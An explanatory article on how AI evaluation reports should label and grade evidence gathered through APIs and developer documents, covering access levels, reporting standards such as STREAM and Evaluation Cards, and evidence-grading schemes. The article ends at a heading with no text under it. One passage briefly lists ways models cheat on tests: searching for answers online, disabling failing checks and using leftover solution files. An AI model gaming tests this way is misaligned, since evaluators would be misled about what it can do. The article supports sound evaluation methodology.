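# How AI evaluation reports should label evidence from APIs and developer documents

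## What an outside evaluator can see, and four kinds of finding

An AI evaluation report describes the tests someone ran on an AI model and what they concluded. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models before release, and outside evaluators such as government institutes, nonprofits and university groups test them too. Outside evaluators rarely have the model itself. Most send it text and read its replies through an application programming interface (API), which paying customers also use to build products. For much of the other information a report needs, such as what data the model was trained on, they rely on what the developer has written or told them.

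A finished report therefore mixes what the evaluator observed with what the evaluator took on the developer's word, and a reader can seldom tell from the wording which is which. The path of a single test question, from the evaluator's computer to the model and back, shows where the difference comes from.

### The path of one request

A test question starts in the harness, the software around the model in a test. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, publishes one called Inspect. The harness adds instructions to the question, sets options such as reasoning effort (how much working the model does before it answers) and sends everything to an endpoint, which is a web address together with a model name. The evaluator can see and save all of this. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the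 European Union), advises evaluators to log the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and every relevant setting, because the logs may be impossible to interpret later without them.

An evaluator can see little beyond the endpoint. The provider's servers match the model name to a checkpoint, one fixed saved version of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The evaluator sees the name but not the checkpoint or how the provider runs it. Some providers quantise a model, storing its weights less precisely to save memory, and the Network warns that two providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. How often endpoints differ or change is discussed later.

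Before a request reaches the model, the developer can add instructions or run the text through a filter. Some of these interventions are visible to an evaluator and others are not, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had both kinds. When its filters for cybersecurity or biology trigger, the API returns a response marked as a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio", as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains. For requests about building frontier language models, Anthropic had written that the safeguards would "not be visible to the user", a passage reproduced in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quoted the methods: altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or applying a small trained add-on to the weights. Anthropic estimated that they would affect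 about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the protests that followed within hours and the company's decision to make the safeguard visible. Under the original design, an evaluator who tested Fable 5 on training infrastructure could have received a deliberately weakened answer that looked like any other. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in a 319-page document, but nothing in the API response pointed to it.

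A request can also go to a different model from the one the evaluator chose. If the evaluator opts in, Anthropic's API passes a refused request to a fallback model, and Inspect has a setting for this. The response then includes the name of the model that answered and a marker at the point where the fallback model took over. But for about an hour after a conversation falls back, later requests in it may go straight to the fallback model, and those responses carry no marker because no model refused anything on that turn. A harness that searches only for the marker would attribute answers from the older Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. The evaluator has to read the model name and the list of attempts in every response. The developer's server supplies the name, so it reveals only the routing that the developer has chosen to disclose.

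The model may write a long chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer. OpenAI's API does not show this raw text. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, developers get a count of the hidden tokens (word fragments), an encrypted copy they can send back with the next request, and a summary if they ask for one. In OpenAI's sample response, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are hidden reasoning. Anyone who runs gpt-oss, OpenAI's openly downloadable model, can return the raw text, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* rules this out for the company's hosted models "for the time being".

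The answer then returns to the harness, which grades it. The training data are never sent along this path, and no setting in the harness would show them.

### Degrees of access

Researchers call this position black-box access, meaning that the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds partial access to the inside. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes in this category the filters' responses, the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, some internal activity, and permission to train the model further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access includes the weights and the full internal activity.

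Papers differ on whether "white-box access" includes training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) places the training data and the training pipeline under white-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts training data in a separate class, "outside-the-box" access, along with source code and the developer's internal test results. If a report lists only "white-box access", readers can't tell whether the evaluator could examine the training data.

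The developer usually decides how much access an outside evaluator gets. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes third-party access as often limited to the API and dependent on the developer's discretion. Invited assessors face limits too. When OpenAI announced four outside assessors in November 2026, one of them, Transluce, had access only to models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI had approved in advance, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

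### What the developer's documents add

Evaluators use three kinds of developer material to fill the many gaps the API leaves. The best known is the system card, in which a developer describes a model, its tests and its safeguards at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 discloses that the two products have the same weights and that Fable 5 has extra safeguards. No outsider could establish this through the API. The card gives much less detail about training data. It describes "a proprietary mix" of public internet text, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, but has no list that an evaluator could search.

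API documentation explains what each field in a response means, which settings exist, and when a fallback occurs. An evaluator can test much of this. API documentation and system cards both change after publication, so a citation without a date may refer to text that no longer exists. Anthropic revised the system card on June 11, 2026 to describe the new, visible safeguard. On June 25 it corrected its account of how it had graded one benchmark, because the earlier version described a change that the published runs did not yet include.

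Evaluators also ask the developer's staff questions in private. The answers can be the most specific evidence available and the hardest for a reader to check. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. OpenAI told Reuters that it redacts confidential material as standard practice and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

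Time pressure increases this dependence, because a team with only a few days has to take a good deal on trust. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before release. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, puts the time often needed at 20 or more.

### Four labels for claims

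Four labels separate what evaluators saw from what they were relying on:

- Observed through the interface: the evaluator saw the result in outputs that an API returned.
- Developer-stated: the claim rests on the developer's word, and the evaluator has not checked it.
- Directly verified: the evaluator checked the claim with access that would have shown it to be false if it were.
- Inferred: the evaluator drew the conclusion from other findings by a stated line of reasoning.

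An evaluator can verify some claims directly without deep access. If a developer claims that its API returns a category with certain refusals, the evaluator can send requests that trigger the filter and check whether the responses include the category. Verifying a claim that two products share the same weights requires the weights themselves, or something that would reveal a substitution. An engineer's detailed private answer remains developer-stated, however convincing, until someone runs a check that could have shown it to be false.

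Each label applies to a single claim, because a report, and often a single sentence, contains several. In an invented example, an evaluator puts 200 chemistry questions to "Model M" through its developer's API, and the model answers 144 (72%) correctly. The developer's documentation gives January 2026 as the training cutoff, the date when the training data end. The questions first appeared in April 2026. The evaluator then writes a sentence that contains five claims: "Model M, whose training data end before these questions appeared, scored 72%, so it can solve chemistry problems that it has never seen."

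The evaluator observes the 72% score through the interface, and it needs no error bar as a count for these 200 questions in this run. Using it to estimate the score on all questions of the same kind is an inference, because it treats the 200 as a random sample, and that estimate does need an error bar. Under that assumption, the standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 66% to 78%.

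Identifying the model involves two findings. The evaluator observed the name "Model M" in the response. The claim that this name refers to the checkpoint in the developer's system card is developer-stated.

The training cutoff is also developer-stated. The evaluator could ask the model about events of February and March 2026, and correct answers would be evidence against the stated date if the harness gave the model no web search. Failure to answer correctly would be only weak evidence for the date, because models often don't know things that are in their training data. This partial check is worth reporting, but it does not make the cutoff "directly verified".

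The claim that the questions were not in the training data is an inference, and it rests on more premises than the sentence states. One is the publication date, which the evaluator can verify if it wrote the questions and kept them private until April. Another is the developer's stated cutoff. A third, usually left unstated, is that the cutoff covers every stage of training. Developers train a model further after the first pass over a large body of text, and Anthropic mentions "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A cutoff for the first stage doesn't show what data went into the second. The questions might also be reworked versions of older ones. Because the conclusion can be no more certain than its weakest premise, the accurate label is "inferred from a developer-stated cutoff".

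Saying that a model "can" do something involves the last inference, from a score to an ability. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what somebody claims, what they tested and whether the two match. It distinguishes a criterion, which a test measures directly, from a construct, which is abstract. Accuracy in arithmetic supports the claim that a model will work as a calculator, but it is weak evidence that the model is intelligent. Similarly, "Model M can answer exam questions like these in this harness" stays close to the criterion, while "Model M can do chemistry" needs evidence about laboratory planning, open-ended problems and much else that 200 exam questions don't test.

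### What a repeated score verifies

Suppose the developer itself had published the 72% score, and the outside evaluator ran the same questions and got nearly the same result. The rerun directly verifies only that this endpoint, with these settings and on this date, scores about 72% on these questions. It would probably also have exposed a made-up figure.

It does not verify what the developer says about the weights. Evidence shifts the odds between two explanations by the ratio of how probable each makes the result:

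odds after the test = odds before × P(score | named checkpoint) / P(score | something else)

If the "something else" is a slightly older checkpoint or a lightly quantised copy that would also score 72%, the ratio is 1, and even a thousand reruns would not change the odds. The rerun would, however, rule out a much weaker substitute. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses the comparison in this second way when it advises evaluators to compare early results with developer-reported scores and investigate large gaps, which may come from a badly served model.

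### Why failure counts for less than success

Once the evaluator has ruled out cheating, a correct solution to a hard task shows that the system behind the endpoint can produce one. Models do find shortcuts, and the Network lists searching for the answers online, disabling failing checks and using solution files left in the test environment. On multiple-choice questions, a model can also guess correctly. But there are few of these other explanations for a correct answer, and the evaluator can test most of them by reading transcripts, cutting off the internet and adding questions.

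A failure has more possible causes, and several are in parts of the system that the evaluator can't see. The prompt may have suited the model badly, or a length limit may have cut the answer short. A filter may have refused the request, or a weaker model may have answered it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* makes the same point about public endpoints, where safeguards can hide the full extent of a model's capability and request limits can leave too few results for statistics. Elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance, removes some of these causes, but the evaluator rarely knows how many remain.

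If a filter had refused 20 of the 56 questions Model M missed, the model's score without the filter would be between 72% and 82%, depending on how many of the 20 it would have got right. An open refusal is visible in the response, so the evaluator can report that range. If the developer had silently weakened the answers instead, the evaluator would have counted all 20 as ordinary mistakes.

According to Anthropic, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because its filters send those requests to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but not those filters, scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development. An outsider who treated Fable 5's results as a measure of its weights would have badly underestimated what the weights can do.

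A single harmful answer refutes the claim that a model always refuses, but ten thousand refusals do not prove it. More generally, one instance shows that a behavior is possible, while failing to find one supports the claim that it is impossible only as far as the search was thorough. "Model M did not solve the task in 50 attempts with this harness" is observed through the interface, but "Model M cannot solve the task" is inferred, so the evaluator should explain why 50 attempts with that harness were a serious try.

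## Describe the test conditions and leave the judgement to the reader

An evaluator who reports that Model M failed a task in 50 attempts can describe the harness, prompts, limits and kind of access, and let readers decide whether that was a serious effort. Since 2025, several research groups have created forms for recording these conditions. The forms differ in length and subject, and none ends with a judgement of how strong the evidence is.

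### Why leave out the grade

People read the same result for different reasons. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who run AI tests or use the results in engineering and policy. Nearly all the technical evaluators wanted to know whether they could rerun a test, while every policy interviewee brought up who had reported the score. A single grade combines these concerns using one set of weights, which won't suit every reader.

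Suppose an evaluator tests Model M's chemistry with the developer's filters switched on. A company that wants to build a chemistry tutor on the API can use the score to see how the model would perform for its students, but the score is much less useful to a biosecurity official who worries about people bypassing the filters. If the report states that the filters were on, both readers can judge how useful the result is to them.

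Readers also have to take a grade on trust, often from the people who ran the test. If the evaluator instead reports allowing 16,000 tokens per answer and no web search, others can repeat the test under those conditions.

Fixed fields also make omissions visible. If a prose report never mentions safeguards, perhaps only a specialist will notice, but on a form the space beside "safeguards" stays blank. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, cites medicine's CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials as a precedent. It scores only the reporting, so a developer can satisfy it with a badly flawed test, as long as the report contains enough for an outsider to find the flaws.

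### What the evaluator could reach

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest set of questions about access. It recommends that every evaluation report cover six kinds of context: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how independent the process was, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators can add this context to an existing report instead of writing a separate card.

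An evaluator states under "access" whether it had black-box, grey-box or white-box access and whether the model's safeguards were on. It lists the documents it received, such as source code, training data or earlier test results, and anything the developer put off limits. It also states how much time, staff and computing power it had. SecureBio, for example, would report its four business days with Astra. Listing training data explicitly also removes the ambiguity in "white-box access".

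The answers on an audit card describe an evaluation as a whole. Suppose the evaluator of Model M writes that it had black-box access, the developer's documentation and two calls with the developer's staff. A reader knows that some of the conclusions may rest on the developer's word, but can't tell which ones. The same description of access covers the 72% score, which the evaluator observed, and the training cutoff, which it was told. An audit card therefore needs to be accompanied by labels for individual claims.

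### Which model, which safeguards, which settings

STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for what developers should publish about chemical and biological benchmarks. Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a fuller requirement, worth one. The criteria on elicitation cover most of what an outsider can't see behind an endpoint:

- Version: developers state which versions of the model they tested and whether any was identical to the one they released. If they tested only a different version, full credit requires some estimate of how its capabilities differ.
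- Safeguards: they list the filters and safety training active in each test, and whether the testers tried to get around them. Full credit requires an account of how hard they tried. Where refusals affected the result, developers should also disclose how far.
- Elicitation methods: they describe the prompts, tools and sampling. For full credit they add details such as token limits, temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of each word) and how they arrived at the prompts.

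A developer knows all the test conditions, but an outside evaluator has to ask about the model version and many of the safeguards. An evaluator testing Claude Fable 5 as first designed could have listed every filter the API reported, missed the hidden one, and still had an entry that looked complete. Each entry in an outside evaluator's report therefore needs a source as well as a value.

Developers sometimes have good reason to withhold an answer, for instance when it would teach people how to get around a filter. STREAM gives them credit if they share the details with an independent body, such as a government institute, and include a statement from it in the report. Readers then rely on that body's word rather than the developer's, so the statement is more useful if the body specifies what it examined.

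McCaslin and colleagues also count only what appears in the report itself. If a benchmark's original paper gives human scores, the developer has to repeat them in the report to get credit. The rule is strict, but it suits API documentation, which may change after an evaluator links to it.

Governments have issued advice on the same fields. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises outside evaluators to document whether safeguards were on and why they chose that setting, to report reasoning effort along with the results, and to keep a record of the settings they tried and discarded. Trying twenty prompts and reporting the best one is a different test from trying only one. The Network also warns that a model's outputs vary even at temperature zero, partly because of how providers batch requests. Two evaluators with identical settings can therefore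 get different answers.

The Network's July 2026 document builds on NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST released an initial public draft on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Network was still citing that draft in July. The draft covers only automated benchmarks, starting with setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, then running the tests, and then analysing and reporting the results. In November, NIST asked for comments on a separate draft about uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

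The Network places the interpretation of results outside its scope. Its advice helps an evaluator record how Model M came to score 72%, but does not cover whether to write that the model "can solve chemistry problems". In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) looks for principles that would apply to every type of evaluator, but accepts that developers, government agencies and independent researchers will follow different norms on disclosure.

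### Who ran the test, and for whom

Every Eval Ever, launched in February 2026, is a common format and public repository for test results, with converters for several testing tools, including Inspect. Reuel and colleagues write that each record has a field named "evaluator_relationship", which can be first-party (the developer ran the test), third-party (an outside body ran it) or collaborative. The field is a brief summary of provenance, meaning who produced a result and how.

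A laboratory paid by the developer and one that has never spoken to the developer could both enter "third-party". Staufer and colleagues ask for details that would distinguish the two: how the evaluator was chosen, who paid, what earlier dealings the two sides had, and whether a contract limits what the evaluator may publish. The confidentiality terms that Reuters described would belong among these details.

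The relationship field also applies to a result as a whole, not to each claim in its interpretation. A fuller record of the Model M test might look like this if 20 of the 56 missed questions had been refusals. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Entry | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Public API, no weights or server logs | Evaluator's own record |
| Model name in responses | "Model M" in all 200 | Observed through the interface |
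| Version tested | Same checkpoint as in the system card | Developer-stated |
| Safeguards | One chemistry filter, no others | Developer-stated |
| Refusals | 20 of 200 responses marked as refusals | Observed through the interface |
| Settings | Temperature 1, up to 16,000 tokens per answer, no web search | Evaluator's own record |
| Training cutoff | January 2026 | Developer-stated |
| Payment | Developer paid and could comment on the draft | Evaluator's own record |

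A single "third-party" tag would cover all eight rows, including the three that rest on the developer's word.

### How Evaluation Cards turn fields into signals

Evaluation Cards, from a research coalition called EvalEval, process such records automatically. The software combines results from Every Eval Ever with benchmark descriptions and model catalogues, then attaches each score to a specific path. For example, it links the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" to accuracy on the advanced part of a 500-question version, as published by the company Artificial Analysis.

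The software also merges different spellings of a model's name, such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", to gather results for the same model. For results obtained through an API, this can combine results from different checkpoints, because "gpt-4-0613" is a dated version, while a provider can move a general name like "gpt-4" from one version to another.

The software then computes four signals, and Reuel and colleagues list the main weakness of each.

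For an ordinary benchmark, the software's reproducibility check looks for a temperature and a maximum number of tokens in the record. For agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, it also looks for the harness, a plan of the evaluation and its limits. If any fields are missing, it flags the record and lists them. The check has no field for random seeds or hardware. An ordinary result can pass without naming the API provider or the date, though an outsider would need both to repeat a test on a hosted model. In its online guide for developers, EvalEval recommends publishing much more, including the harness version, the seeds and runnable code.

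**Completeness.** This signal belongs to a benchmark rather than to a single result. The software goes through 28 fields, gives partial credit for those that are partly filled, and produces a number between 0 and 1. If all the fields count equally, the calculation is:

completeness = total credit for filled fields / 28

The number measures how thoroughly a test is documented. A poor test with thorough documentation scores higher than a good test with little, so a score of 0.9 doesn't show that a test is good.

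To describe provenance, the software copies the relationship field, notes whether more than one party has reported the result, and lists the benchmark's known risks. Evaluators describe their own relationship to the developer, and the software doesn't check what they enter, so an evaluator that conceals a contract gets the same tag as one that has none. The risk notes come from automatically generated benchmark descriptions, so anything missing from those descriptions is also missing from the notes.

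When there are two or more reports of the same result, the software flags any that differ by more than 5% and shows which settings differed. It uses the same threshold for every test and does not account for chance. If 5% means five percentage points, suppose two evaluators each test a model on 200 questions drawn at random from a large pool, and the model's true score is 72%. Each result has a standard error of about 3.2 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of √2 × 3.2, or about 4.5 points, so chance alone would produce a flag about 27% of the time. With 10,000 questions each, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.6 points. A three-point gap would then almost certainly be real, but the software would not flag it.

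The signal is also unavailable for most results, because 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in the collection have been reported by only one party. A later section covers how often the reports disagree when there are two.

Reuel and colleagues assign no letter grades or pass marks. Choosing the 28 fields and the 5% threshold still required judgement, but a reader can see the scores and settings behind the flag, which a letter grade would not allow.

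### How much evaluators have disclosed

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, giving 0 for no information on a topic, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account. The reports averaged 1.25 on what was evaluated and 1.15 on how, but only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on integrity. Seven gave some information about access, and none gave a full account. Outside evaluators sometimes did no better than developers. Of three reports by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, one scored 1 on access and two scored 0.

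Staufer and colleagues found that only two of 21 laws, standards and company policies called for evaluators to report their access: the EU's AI Act with its draft code of practice, and the International AI Safety Report.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. All three had helped write the standard. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately before the group settled any disagreements, and they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The results depended heavily on the test:

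| Model report | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI's o3, on long-form biological risk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, best result on any test | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, best result on any test | 5 of 19 |

Together, the reports covered more of STREAM's criteria than any single report did. Each of 16 criteria, out of 23, was partly met by at least one report, so most of what STREAM requires was already feasible for at least one developer. No report met the other seven. None included an example question or a full account of elicitation, and none specified what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

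All three reports appeared before STREAM, so the developers were not trying to follow it. The sample leaves out companies that published little or nothing on these risks, so its reporting is probably better than the industry's was at the time. Three reports from 2025 can't show what developers disclose now. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

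Evaluation Cards has the largest count. Its June 9, 2026 version covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results (101,843 in the abstract and 101,955 in the main text). Reuel and colleagues grouped these into 50,461 entries, each for one model, one benchmark and one way of scoring. Of these entries, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one basic reproducibility field. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every agentic entry lacked both the evaluation plan and its limits.

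Developers and third parties had both reported results for 180 model-benchmark pairs. For these pairs, the developers' records had an average of 0.0% of the basic fields filled in, and the third parties' records had 16.6%.

These figures cover only the records that the software collected, not everything evaluators have published. The software takes many scores from leaderboards, which can list a score without the settings its developer described in an appendix. Reed and colleagues found that many model reports do give basic information about elicitation. The 0.0% figure therefore shows that developers' settings rarely reach the shared record, but it doesn't prove that developers publish none.

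The benchmarks' median completeness was 10.7%, or three of 28 fields. But many of the fields are filled from automatically generated descriptions, which only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had. The low median probably reflects the missing descriptions as well as thin documentation by the benchmarks' creators.

### When nobody fills in the form

One objection to all these schemes is that evaluators won't complete them. Reuel and colleagues concede that similar forms have not been widely adopted, and Staufer and colleagues expect the extra work to burden small organisations and urgent evaluations most. An evaluator with four days for testing may reasonably prefer running another test to filling in a form.

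If most evaluators leave a field blank, a blank also stops being informative. Suppose half of all entries have a flaw that the missing settings would expose, and evaluators always leave the fields blank for those entries. If 96.5% of all entries are blank, then 93% of the sound entries must be blank too. A blank therefore multiplies the odds of a flaw by only 1/0.93, or about 1.08. It would be stronger evidence if disclosure were normal. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both gave human scores for a virology test in their spring 2025 reports, so Google DeepMind's omission of them stood out.

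Software can reduce the work of reporting test conditions. Inspect already records temperature and token limits, and a converter can copy them into a public record without anyone filling in a form. Reuel and colleagues also accept partly completed records, so an evaluator doesn't have to wait until it has every answer. McCaslin and colleagues tried to ask only for what a careful evaluator would already know, and many of their sample answers took only a few sentences.

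Software can log settings such as temperature, but it won't record the phone call in which an engineer explained which filters were on, or who paid for the evaluation. These are the details readers most need to separate what the evaluator observed from what the developer said. A person has to write them down, but there are few of them. An evaluator could let software record the settings and write by hand where it learned the model's version, safeguards and training cutoff, along with its financial ties to the developer.

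Giving a reason for each blank would also help. An empty box could mean "not visible through the API", "the developer declined to answer" or "we did not ask", which are very different. A reason takes only a few words, and it keeps the blank informative even when most other evaluators leave the same field empty.

### When readers can't weigh the fields

A complete form can still mislead someone who doesn't know the subject. OpenAI's o3 report included a virology test on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. The report disclosed that the test was "single select", meaning the model had to pick one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that both models may have reached the ceiling of the easier version.

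OpenAI had disclosed the condition that mattered. A specialist might have suspected a ceiling effect, but most readers would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. Many people who base decisions on such reports are not specialists. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers often read evaluation reports only at a high level because they lack time and technical background.

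Reuel and colleagues respond by showing the same record in two modes. The research mode lists missing fields and differences in settings. The summary mode, which readers see first, puts these in plain sentences, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also has short notes on what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. A reader who doubts a summary can switch to the research mode for the details.

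This works well when information is missing, because software can turn an empty field into a sentence without any knowledge of virology. It is less certain to help in a case like o3's, where no field was empty. A useful caveat there would have warned that the easier format might hide differences between strong models, and an expert would have had to write it. Choosing the "main" caveat is also a judgement about what matters most, although readers can question a written caveat more easily than a letter grade.

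The interviewees liked the cards, and one said they saved a lot of time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it comes from a dozen people talking to the cards' own designers, who have not yet run systematic usability tests. Nobody has shown that policymakers draw better conclusions from the summaries than from an ordinary report.

For evidence from an API, the plain-language version also has to keep the source of each statement. Evaluators should write "The developer told us that its chemistry filter was on, and we could not check whether there were others" instead of "The chemistry filter was on", because only the developer could know that it was. The longer sentence is nearly as easy to read, and a reader needs no technical training to see the difference.

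## Grade each finding by how well it was checked

A report can name the source of every statement and still leave readers unsure how much to rely on each one. For example, the label "developer-stated" could cover both a refusal category in Model M that any customer could test and a training cutoff that no customer can properly test. Grades would help a health official with one afternoon to read forty findings tell such claims apart. If evaluators all used the same scale, the official could also compare Model M's report with a rival's.

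Grades are most useful when the evaluator knows more than a form can record. After weeks of reading transcripts and questioning engineers, an evaluator can usually judge a test's weak points better than someone who has only a list of settings. Without a grade, readers will still form an opinion, perhaps from how confident the prose sounds. Reuel and colleagues left grades out of Evaluation Cards because readers weigh the same facts differently, but that reason matters less for an official who has no way to weigh them.

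Intelligence agencies and medical reviewers have graded evidence for decades, and AI researchers have begun to propose their own scales. These scales differ in what they grade.

### The NATO code: source and information

British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty code during the Second World War, and NATO adopted it. An officer who receives a report gives it a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. These definitions come from a 2003 NATO standard that Dragos transcribed on a research forum:

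| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable: successful before, some doubt remains | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable: used occasionally, some confidence | 3 | Possibly true: unconfirmed, but fits what is known |
| D | Not usually reliable: wrong more often than right | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with what is known |
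| E | Unreliable: unworthy of any confidence | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier information |
| F | Cannot be judged: never used before | 6 | Cannot be judged: nothing to compare it with |

The officer has to choose the letter and the number independently. For example, a report from a known liar gets E1 if other people confirm it, and a report from a trusted source gets A5 if it contradicts everything else. F and 6 mean that the officer has no basis for a judgement, so they are not the worst ratings.

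A rating of 1 requires certainty that the confirmation came from a different source. If the officer can't guarantee that the two sources are independent, the information can get a 2 at best, however often someone repeats it.

### Directive 203: information, assumptions and judgements

US intelligence analysts work under a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) recounts that Congress demanded common standards in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and a 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The main text is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), and ODNI approved its latest revision in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*.

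Analysts have to distinguish underlying information, assumptions and judgements. Underlying information is what sources reported. An assumption is something the analyst supposes to frame or support an argument. A judgement is a conclusion drawn from the information, the analysis and the assumptions. The analyst has to state any assumption that an argument depends on or that fills an important gap, and explain how the judgement would be affected if the assumption were wrong.

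ODNI also requires a description of the sources, such as their access, motives and possible bias. A developer's statement about its own model would therefore count as information from a source with a commercial interest. It would become an assumption if an evaluator used it to fill a gap.

Analysts express uncertainty as likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is how probable the event is, and ODNI defines the terms for it: "likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. Confidence is how well supported the judgement is, based on factors such as the number and quality of sources. Analysts are not allowed to state both in the same sentence, because readers might confuse them. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) object that the two are not really independent. An analyst who gives an event a 99% chance has left very little room for error, so adding "low confidence" would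 make no sense.

The directive does not include a grade for each statement, but ODNI staff use a rubric based on it to rate whole reports from "poor" to "excellent" on most criteria.

### GRADE: a starting level and reasons to move

Medical reviewers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate all the evidence on one outcome, such as whether a drug reduces deaths. The rating is high, moderate, low or very low certainty.

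The starting level depends on how researchers did the studies. Randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, start at high. Observational studies, which record what happened to patients who received different treatments anyway, usually start at low. Reviewers then lower the rating by one or two levels for each serious problem of five kinds:

- Risk of bias: flaws in how researchers ran the studies.
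- Inconsistency: the studies disagree without a good explanation.
- Indirectness: the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in question.
- Imprecision: there are too few data to narrow the estimate.
- Publication bias: unfavourable results have probably gone unpublished.

They can also raise the rating, usually for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the remaining distortions would probably have hidden the effect rather than created it.

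Reviewers publish the reason for each change, so a reader who thinks they lowered a grade too much for a small sample can reverse that change and keep the rest of the assessment.

### AI Assurance Levels: how deep an audit went

In January 2026, a group of researchers proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for independent audits of frontier AI developers. The levels describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They differ from the access levels AL1 to AL3, discussed in a later section, which describe only what an evaluator can access.

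| Level | Duration | Main access | Scope | Deception it can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several checkpoints, chains of thought and token scores; filters can be switched off | One system and related decisions | Almost none: auditors largely take the company's word |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, some training data and logs, internal safety documents, staff interviews | One or more systems and wider company practices | Can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but assumes no active deception |
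| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, extensive continuous monitoring | Presumptively everything the company does | Most concealment, but not tampering with the monitoring or collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections by several teams | The whole company, including its hardware | Determined and well-funded deception, except by wholly new methods |

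The designers recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. When they wrote, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 not feasible.

An AAL applies to a whole audit, which can contain both strong and weak findings. Suppose an AAL-1 team watches a model write a working exploit, and the developer also tells the team that it withheld no cybersecurity data from the training records. Both findings would appear in a "limited assurance" report, although the team saw the exploit itself and has only the developer's word about the records. If the same two findings appeared in an AAL-4 audit, the evidence for each would be the same. A high AAL also doesn't mean the findings are favorable, since an auditor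 could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

Some features of the proposal would also suit grades for single claims. Under the proposal, certification would lapse or drop when something material changes, such as the model version. An evaluator could similarly set a grade for Model M to expire, for example when the developer changes the endpoint. Auditors would also draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without an adequate reason.

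### One repeated score under each scheme

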